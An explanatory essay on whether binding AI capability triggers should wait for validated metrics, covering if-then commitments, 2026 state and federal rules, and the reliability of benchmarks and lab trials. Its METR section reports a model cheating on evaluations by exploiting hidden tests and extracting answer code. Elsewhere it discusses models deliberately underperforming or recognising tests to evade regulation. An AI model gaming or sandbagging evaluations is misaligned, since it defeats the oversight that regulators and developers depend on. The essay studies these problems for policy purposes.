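# Should binding AI triggers wait for better capability measurement?

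## What a binding AI trigger is and why its timing is disputed

A binding AI trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to take a specified step when there is a specified sign that its system has become dangerous. The step might be tighter security, limits on who may use the system, or a halt to its release. The sign is usually a result on a test of the system's capabilities. The rule is binding when a law, a regulator or a contract enforces it, so that the developer cannot waive it on its own.

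Even the people who proposed such rules concede that the tests are unreliable, so legislators, regulators and company boards have to decide when to make triggers binding. Some people would delay binding triggers until researchers have developed validated metrics, meaning measures shown to track the real danger with a known error. Others would bind developers using existing measures and correct the rule while it is in force.

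### The parts of a trigger

Most proposals derive from the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has some dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it through one long example about biological weapons in a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and few of them want to. A model that could advise as well as a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone with access to the model.

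To define the dangerous capability, Karnofsky imagined a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the capability if its interactive advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

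Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only with safeguards that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The weights need guarding because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so safeguards on a chat service would not prevent misuse if the weights leaked.

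Any such rule has four parts. One is the indicator, the quantity or finding that someone checks. Ideally it would come from an experiment in which novices with the model, and a control group without it, tried to make and release the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead use a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick and was the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but a model that passes them is not necessarily one.

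Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing for that moment with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. A model that passed them might still be harmless in the world, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. He thought they should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

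The threshold is the indicator value that triggers the response. Because the available tests are easier than the feared act, a careful drafter sets the threshold somewhat below the point of danger, accepting some false alarms to gain time. The response is what the developer must then do, which here means the two safeguards or a halt.

The last part is the decider, the person or body that declares the threshold crossed. It is often neglected in drafts. The decider hardly matters when the indicator is a precise number that anyone can read, but when the indicator is vague, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in an early OpenAI policy, whether the threshold has been crossed depends mostly on the decider's judgement.

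### Company policies, process rules and substantive rules

A company's own safety policy can contain all four parts and still not be binding. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published such a policy by mid-2024. The company can change its policy later, as Anthropic did in 2026, or include an escape clause from the start. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the commitments came close to building a more capable model. This is a reasonable precaution for a company that makes voluntary commitments while competing with others, but it leaves the decision with the party that a halt would hurt most. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he wrote that developers should eventually face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves.

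A law can bind developers without containing a capability trigger. A process rule governs how developers work and report, for instance by requiring them to publish a safety plan or notify the state of an accident within 72 hours. A substantive rule governs what they may build or release. The distinction is less clear when a law requires a developer to keep a safety framework and act on it. That duty is binding, and the framework may well include a threshold, but the developer chose the threshold and can change it at the next review.

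A 2024 editorial in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described three positions. Some people wanted commitments to stay voluntary. Others wanted governments to make companies write and keep commitments but let the companies decide the content, as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year, would have done. A third group wanted governments to write the commitments themselves. The editorial favored the second position. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore promises that nobody enforced, but that too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to contain them to justify putting particular triggers into statute.

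### Two positions on timing

The case for waiting is that a trigger based on a poor indicator will fire on harmless models, which hurts the developer and everyone who would have used them. It will also miss dangerous models, and people may relax because a rule is in force. Statutes are slow to amend, while the science behind them moves quickly. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the evaluations and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also warns that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies. Someone who holds this view can still take the danger seriously. They may want the state to gather evidence first, through reporting duties, and impose hard limits once evaluators can say how often the test is wrong.

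Advocates of early adoption reply that the metrics will not mature on their own. A rule with consequences gives evaluators a definite target and gives a company's security and misuse teams a deadline to staff for. Developers who have to apply the rule learn which tests are practical. In his *Sketch*, Karnofsky argued that companies that waited for thorough research on every component could wait for years while capabilities advanced, and he observed that the same companies were not waiting for consensus before building larger systems. Transformer added that if lawmakers begin only when a model crosses the threshold, and then need another 24 months, the rule may come too late to help. These advocates therefore prefer an imperfect trigger that binds now and includes terms for its own correction.

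Karnofsky made his argument about learning mostly with voluntary policies in mind, which a company can revise whenever it learns something. To extend the argument to binding rules, advocates have to show that people learn something from binding rules that they would not learn from voluntary ones, or that the protection binding rules give in the meantime is worth the lost flexibility. People who would wait can accept everything Karnofsky wrote about experimenting and still deny that it extends to binding rules.

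### What binds in December 2026

Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment gave an example timetable. For one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society bodies would publish voluntary commitments, while those that already had them would run the tests and revise their commitments based on what worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would then become more important. Regulation would follow once the practices were mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now". Until then, policymakers could ask questions and offer incentives, but he judged it "likely too early to prescribe adherence to specific if-then commitments".

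Two years after that essay was September 2026. He had made the date conditional on practice having matured, so its passing does not prove that binding triggers should now be adopted. But his "too early" was a judgement about 2024, and we can't assume it still holds.

Laws have arrived before most of the auditing, and in a different form from the one he sketched. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the field from late November 2026, lists California's frontier AI act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. All three states have passed process rules, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In New York, coverage depends on the computing power used in training, and the heavier duties depend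 on revenue, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Neither figure measures what the model can do. New York's penalties are modest for firms of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union is a less clear case. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The Act also has a compute threshold, but Article 51 separately lets the Commission designate individual models as posing systemic risk, so compute need not be the only indicator.

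The American federal government has come closest to a trigger based on measured capability, but it made developers' participation voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold. The government can then review the model for up to 30 days before release, but only if its developer opts in, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

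Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. It cited possible jailbreaks, or ways of talking a model out of its restrictions. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal. The lack of a binding trigger did not prevent a binding halt, but it meant there was no known threshold for imposing or ending one.

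On 29 September, the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord that covers some of the auditing Karnofsky had expected to come before regulation. The signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

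Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but it has substantive proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The bill they consider strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately but delay most other measures for 18 months, until mid-2028 if it passed in January 2027.

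Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill's indicator is a forecast of harm, so a judge would still have to decide what a test result implies about deaths and damage.

| Instrument | Indicator | Threshold | Response | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute; group revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million a year | Publish, report, register | Developer classifies itself; a state office oversees |
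| Executive order of June 2026 | Benchmark of hacking ability | Classified | Up to 30 days of government review, if the developer opts in | NSA Director |
| Export-control order of June 2026 | Reported jailbreak | None reported | Suspend access | Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Block on release or use | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

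According to these accounts, none of the three state laws makes a safeguard or a halt depend on a model's measured capability. The question of timing is therefore still open for American lawmakers.

### The questions a decision-maker must answer

The order of the questions matters because the answer to an early one can settle the rest. If a regulator's indicator turns out to be sound, the regulator has no reason to wait.

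1. What can the available indicator show, and how often is it wrong? A test may be good enough to clear weak models and useless for judging strong ones.
2. What would waiting buy? Somebody should be able to name the research that would validate the metric and say roughly when it will finish, and also what an early rule would make hard to undo.
3. What would a live rule teach that research and voluntary policies would not?
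4. Which costs more over the likely delay, the misses that come from having no trigger or the false alarms and misses that come from a poor one?
5. Do the people who call the metric immature have a standard of maturity that they would accept, or would they object to any trigger?
6. If the trigger should bind now, what goes into each of its four parts, and when does it lapse or come up for review?
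7. Who may change it afterwards, on what evidence, and what stops them from loosening it each time a model comes near the threshold?

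## Judging whether a capability measure can carry a trigger

A capability measure can work well for one kind of trigger and be useless for another. Some triggers need a measure that can rule a capability out, so that a developer whose model scores low may release it without extra safeguards. Others need a measure that can rule the capability in, so that a high score justifies a halt.

According to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), failing a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if every model that could do the dangerous task would also pass the test. Passing shows that a model has the capability only if all, or nearly all, models that pass could do the task. The quick biology questions that Karnofsky described may well meet the first condition, but they do not meet the second, so a regulator can conclude very little once models pass them. Epoch AI's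 *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 and added stricter protections because it could not clearly rule the danger out.

An imprecise measure can still rule out a worrying level of capability if the whole uncertainty interval lies well below that level. In late 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. The interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, an almost fivefold range. METR still judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, partly because OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's architecture or training.

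### Five checks on an indicator

An auditor can ask the same five questions of any indicator. Whether a fault causes false alarms or misses matters as much as its size, because a legislator may accept some of one but almost none of the other.

| Check | Faults that cause misses | Faults that cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track the real capability? | The test demands skills that the dangerous act does not need, or omits a route to the harm | The test is easier than the dangerous act, or rewards general ability |
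| Does it repeat? | A dangerous model near the threshold scores low by chance | A harmless model near the threshold scores high by chance |
| Can it register high values? | The threshold lies above the range the test can measure | The drafter lowers the threshold to a level the test can still measure |
| Did the evaluators draw out the model's full ability? | They used weak tools, too few attempts or a version that refuses | They gave the model help that no real user would have |
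| Could the model or the developer distort it? | The model underperforms, or the developer submits a weaker version | The model cheats, or saw the answers in training |

Researchers call the property in the top row construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. These were conference benchmarks published up to 2024, and few were tests for danger, so the figures do not show how good the tests in developers' safety policies are. Auditors can still use the review's checklist to look for a precise definition,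 a list of what the test leaves out, separate measurement of each sub-skill, and controls for unrelated demands such as a strict answer format.

Correlations between test scores can also help show what a test measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria from psychological testing. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should not track scores on tests of other abilities as closely (discriminant validity). If scores on a virology test follow scores on a mathematics test almost perfectly, the virology test probably measures general ability, and a trigger that relies on it will fire on any sufficiently strong model. The auditor should also check how far a result carries over to other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that models' scores were 40 to 100 times lower when it applied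 its software measure to tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

To check whether a measure repeats, an auditor needs to run it again and also try other reasonable choices of tasks, testing software and statistical method. The results should be about the same. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. METR does publish such comparisons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's result on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 when METR changed its testing software. Both figures had wide uncertainty intervals. A difference of this size affects a trigger only if the threshold is close to the measured values.

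The check for high values mostly consists of counting the test items near and above the proposed threshold. A test with many items overall may still have very few in that range.

To check whether a test measured a model's full ability, the auditor has to find out which version the evaluators tested and what help it had. The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what a model could do if someone got round the safeguards, and it discloses which versions it received. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators might be able to justify a claim to have measured full ability when the concern is human misuse, because they can give themselves better access than the public has. They saw no way to justify the claim in 2024 for models that act on their own, because such a model might have abilities that nobody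 knows how to draw out, or might deliberately do badly.

Distortion by developers is harder to judge, because a binding trigger changes their incentives. At present they mostly want high scores. The post *How to game the METR plot* argued that METR's readings in 2025 depended on only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, and that their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. But a company that faces a halt if its model scores too high has a reason to prefer a low score, and evaluators used to guarding against inflated results may be less practiced at spotting deflated ones. Models can also sometimes recognize when they are being tested, which gives auditors another reason to doubt a low score.

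All of this requires documents that a regulator may not have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, notes that the major developers turn their thresholds into tests in very different ways. It also cites a finding from STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that no model report met the standard's criteria. A regulator may therefore have to order disclosure before it can conduct an audit.

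### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, which METR reports as the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended.

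In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon with them discarded and with them counted as successes. The table compares the results with two hypothetical triggers, each of which fires when the central estimate passes its threshold.

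| Treatment of cheating | Estimate in hours (95% interval) | Threshold of 4 hours | Threshold of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 (5 to 40) | Fires | Silent, but the interval includes 24 |
| Discard | 71 (13 to 11,400) | Fires | Fires, but the interval includes 24 |
| Count as success | More than 270 | Fires | Fires |

For a four-hour threshold, the scoring makes no difference, because both intervals lie wholly above it. A regulator who cared about that level would have no reason to call the measure immature, provided that software tasks were the right thing to measure. For a 24-hour threshold, the result depends on how cheating is scored. Counting every cheated attempt as a failure risks a miss, because the model might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting them all as successes risks a false alarm, because stealing the answer to a research problem does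 not show that a model can do research. If the trigger is for hacking ability, however, breaking into the hidden parts of a test is itself some evidence of danger.

A 24-hour time horizon would have been hard to measure even for an honest model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks all readings above 16 hours as unreliable. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The enlarged suite was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

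The length estimates for long tasks are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80 percent of them within a factor of four of the true length. The same analysis found an odder problem in the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon to 9 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and removing them made it steeper. A trigger set at 10 hours would therefore have fired for the actual model but not for an otherwise identical one that never failed easy tasks.

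Excluding the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite, cut the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the analyst thought the scores looked legitimate, so they are probably not distorted. Still, the drop shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on a few tasks.

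METR did not regard any of its three figures for Sol as robust, but it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable judgement, though a rule based only on the time horizon could not have produced it. However, an argument from the trend would fail for a model that broke the trend, and some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model was under review. METR warned that the public should not rely on the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

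### The novice laboratory trial

A laboratory trial with human participants comes much closer to the feared event than a set of software tasks does. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the group without (6.6 percent).

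Nine successes in total are too few to support much of a comparison, so this result does not prove that the models did not help. The researchers had planned for higher success rates, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, so a trigger that fired only on a statistically significant difference would have missed such a model about 64 percent of the time. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from about 7 percent to about 12 percent, an increase that matters if the task is dangerous.

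Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. How a regulator could use this estimate depends on the rule's threshold. If the rule covered models that triple a novice's chance of success, the estimate would place these models below the threshold, at least for users like these. It could not determine whether they double that chance, because 2 lies inside the interval. It also does not firmly establish that the models helped at all, though the analysis put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent.

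A finer outcome measure would have helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81 to 96 percent across tasks. Auditors of a trial like this should check what it recorded besides final success, since partial progress can reveal an effect that does not show up in completion rates.

The trial also has problems with elicitation. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes to analyze. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, so the trial may understate the danger. Other features could make it overstate the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set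 up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks, so success in the trial is easier than success outside it.

The result is also dated. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The researchers caution against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence about how to measure laboratory help for a trigger, but it provides limited evidence about any model a regulator would now have to judge.

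### A coding benchmark with broken tasks

SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects. It does not test dangerous capability, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that accurate measurement of this kind matters for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its safety thresholds. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

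In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. After AI agents examined each one, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the set. Software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the set was broken. A separate audit by an individual, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

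A regulator cannot correct for this by adding 30 points to every score, because some faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject correct solutions, which understates a model's ability and would cause misses. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete work, which overstates ability and would cause false alarms. The engineers considered overly lenient tests the main fault in 9.4 percent of the whole benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1 percent, so the balance between the two kinds of error is also uncertain.

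If 27 to 34 percent of the tasks are broken, at most 73 percent are sound, so the top-scoring model, which passed 80.3 percent, must have passed some broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for part of this, and so could copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. With a threshold of 75 percent, a model that honestly solved every sound task could stay below the threshold while a weaker model that copied answers crossed it.

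Wide use and a developer's endorsement are poor evidence that a benchmark is sound. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, meaning that the tasks had appeared in models' training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew that recommendation five months later.

### Ranking models without placing a threshold

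Some measures put models in roughly the right order, but a regulator cannot use them to determine where any model stands on an absolute scale. When METR revised its task suite in January, for example, the seven models with both an old and a new estimate in its published comparison kept the same order. But the estimate for GPT-5 rose 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57 percent. A trigger set at three hours would not have fired for GPT-5 under the old suite but would have fired under the new one, although the model was the same.

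A regulator could try to use only the ranking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes comparing a new model with previously evaluated models to judge relative risk. If the new model does consistently worse than one that people have used without harm, a regulator has some reason to clear it. If it does better, the regulator can no longer rely on the older model's record, but the comparison doesn't show that the new model is dangerous.

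People disagree about how finely METR's suite can rank models. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was plainly better. Overlapping intervals somewhat exaggerate the difficulty of telling models apart. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the error in a comparison between two models is smaller than the error in either score, as METR noted in January. In May, METR still thought that the suite could identify a model far ahead of the field.

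Comparing new models with old ones assumes that they take the test in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol's standard score of 11.3 hours put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Mythos, which had scored at least 16 hours. When cheating was counted as success, Sol's estimate was far above both. A trigger based on this comparison would have spared the regulator from choosing a threshold in hours, but someone would still have had to decide how to score the cheating.

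## The case for waiting until metrics are validated

People who would delay binding triggers mostly object to imposing costly duties based on tests that may not measure the danger. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and fifteen other academics wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard. On that principle, a halt to deployment needs much stronger evidence than a duty to report. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter condition, which would rule out many light duties too. In a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

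Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the academics published. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the California bill as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a minimum training cost of $100 million added by a later amendment. Developers of those models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

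In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with the bill's sponsor that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted a rule informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not say what such an analysis would have to show.

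The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required developers to publish and follow safety protocols they chose themselves. That is a fair reply to anyone who called the bill a heavy commitment. But the bill also imposed a duty of reasonable care, and the state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a critical harm.

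### False alarms and misses

A trigger can lose people's trust even if its test is fairly good. Suppose that developers release 40 models in a year and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models, and also fires on 20 percent of harmless ones, would produce on average 1.8 correct alarms and 7.6 false ones. Four alarms in five would be false. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

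πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model, and f is the chance that it fires on a harmless one. While dangerous models are rare, harmless ones will account for most of the alarms unless f is very small. After several false alarms, developers will contest the next one and officials will hesitate to enforce it. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay on why comprehensive AI regulation was premature, warned that getting it wrong could "spend valuable political capital".

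The same formula shows that this argument weakens over time, as dangerous models become more common. If 20 of the 40 models were dangerous, the same test would give 18 correct alarms and four false ones. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. A developer that has to repeat a test under supervision loses some weeks, while one that has to withdraw a product may lose its customers. The argument is therefore strong against an early trigger for a halt, but much weaker against an early trigger for closer testing or better security.

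Misses are better documented than false alarms, at least for training compute. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. The bill's drafters had assumed that more training compute meant more capability. With o1, capability also depended on how much compute the model used while answering. Bommasani and colleagues had written that there was "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in American and European policy.

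However, this episode does not show that legislators should wait for better capability tests. SB 1047's coverage of models was based on compute, not on measurements of what they could do. A coding or hacking test would have detected o1-mini's ability regardless of how OpenAI had trained it. If anything, the compute threshold's failure is a reason to use capability evaluations, imperfect as they are, alongside compute or instead of it.

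False alarms can also happen without a written trigger, as in the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order barred even the company's foreign employees from using the models, and that Anthropic called the reported jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. If Anthropic was right, the government imposed a halt based on an indicator that could not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from its competitors.

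### Early errors in lasting statutes

A company can correct a bad threshold when it next revises its policy, but a legislature may never return to one it has written into law. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, describe how firms adapt their business models to a statute once it is in force, and how the specialists who handle compliance become a constituency for keeping it. The rule can also spread beyond the place that adopted it. California's flammability standard for furniture fabric in effect became a national one before people understood the health costs of the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it.

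The two legal scholars count the compute thresholds in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as early errors of this kind. Legislators meant to cover only the very largest models, but as training runs grow, more and more ordinary models will exceed the thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that covering so many models would distract a small regulator from the ones that matter most. The same threshold can therefore miss models like o1-mini at first and later cover models it was not meant to reach.

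The threshold's history since 2024 supports the argument. After SB 1047 was vetoed, New York adopted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so did a 2026 Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. By then, critics had been pointing out the flaw for about two years. Drafters may have had good reasons to keep the figure, since a familiar threshold makes state laws easier to align, but keeping it is the kind of inertia that Dickinson and Frazier describe.

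Leicht describes a similar pattern in the European Union, where drafters repeatedly aimed at the technology of the moment and then had to adjust. The AI Act began as a law about deployed systems. When general-purpose models became the main concern, legislators added provisions for them late in the process, including a compute threshold and duties that applied before release. Developers then shifted toward using more computing power when models run and releasing models in frequent small steps, and the EU had to adjust again through a code of practice.

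Two law and policy professors, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, reply in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that legislators can change a rule when they know more, and that declining to act is also a decision with consequences. But they concede much of the point by accepting that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, even when new evidence suggests a change.

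Dickinson and Frazier suggest three clauses that would make a statute easier to correct. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays the rule until some condition is met, such as the existence of standard metrics or a competent testing body. A third clause requires a review of whether the rule worked. They doubt that American legislators will write such clauses, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. If they are right, the argument for waiting gets stronger. But waiting also depends on the legislature to pass a law promptly when the metrics are ready, and a legislature that cannot be trusted to revise a law may also fail to do that.

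The persistence argument applies most strongly to numbers and test names written into the statute. If the statute only describes the capability that requires safeguards and lets a regulator choose the test, less of the law is hard to change. Such a law can still go wrong, but the regulator could replace a saturated test without another legislative vote.

### Gaming

A binding trigger gives developers a reason to prefer low scores, which Leicht thinks creates a dilemma for any conditional rule. If the condition is vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel, companies cannot predict when the rule will apply to them. If it is specific, they can manipulate the result. They might train a model toward the test or, what worries him more, make a highly capable model do badly so that it escapes regulation. In 2025 he judged that leading evaluations were not ready to withstand such manipulation.

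Even training compute, which seems simple to measure, can be counted in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a regulator would have to answer, including whether the total covers compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that continues to learn after release. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever interpretation kept it below. Regulators who suspected this would have to audit training practices in detail, at considerable expense to both sides and perhaps with no gain in safety.

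The bills now before Congress mostly avoid this by being vague. For example, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, under safety standards that the government would set later. This gives developers less of a fixed target but also little warning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A company's total spending would be harder to disguise than the properties of one model. But a spending threshold only identifies which developers a regulator should watch. It cannot show when one of their models has become dangerous, so a rule that requires a halt would still need another indicator.

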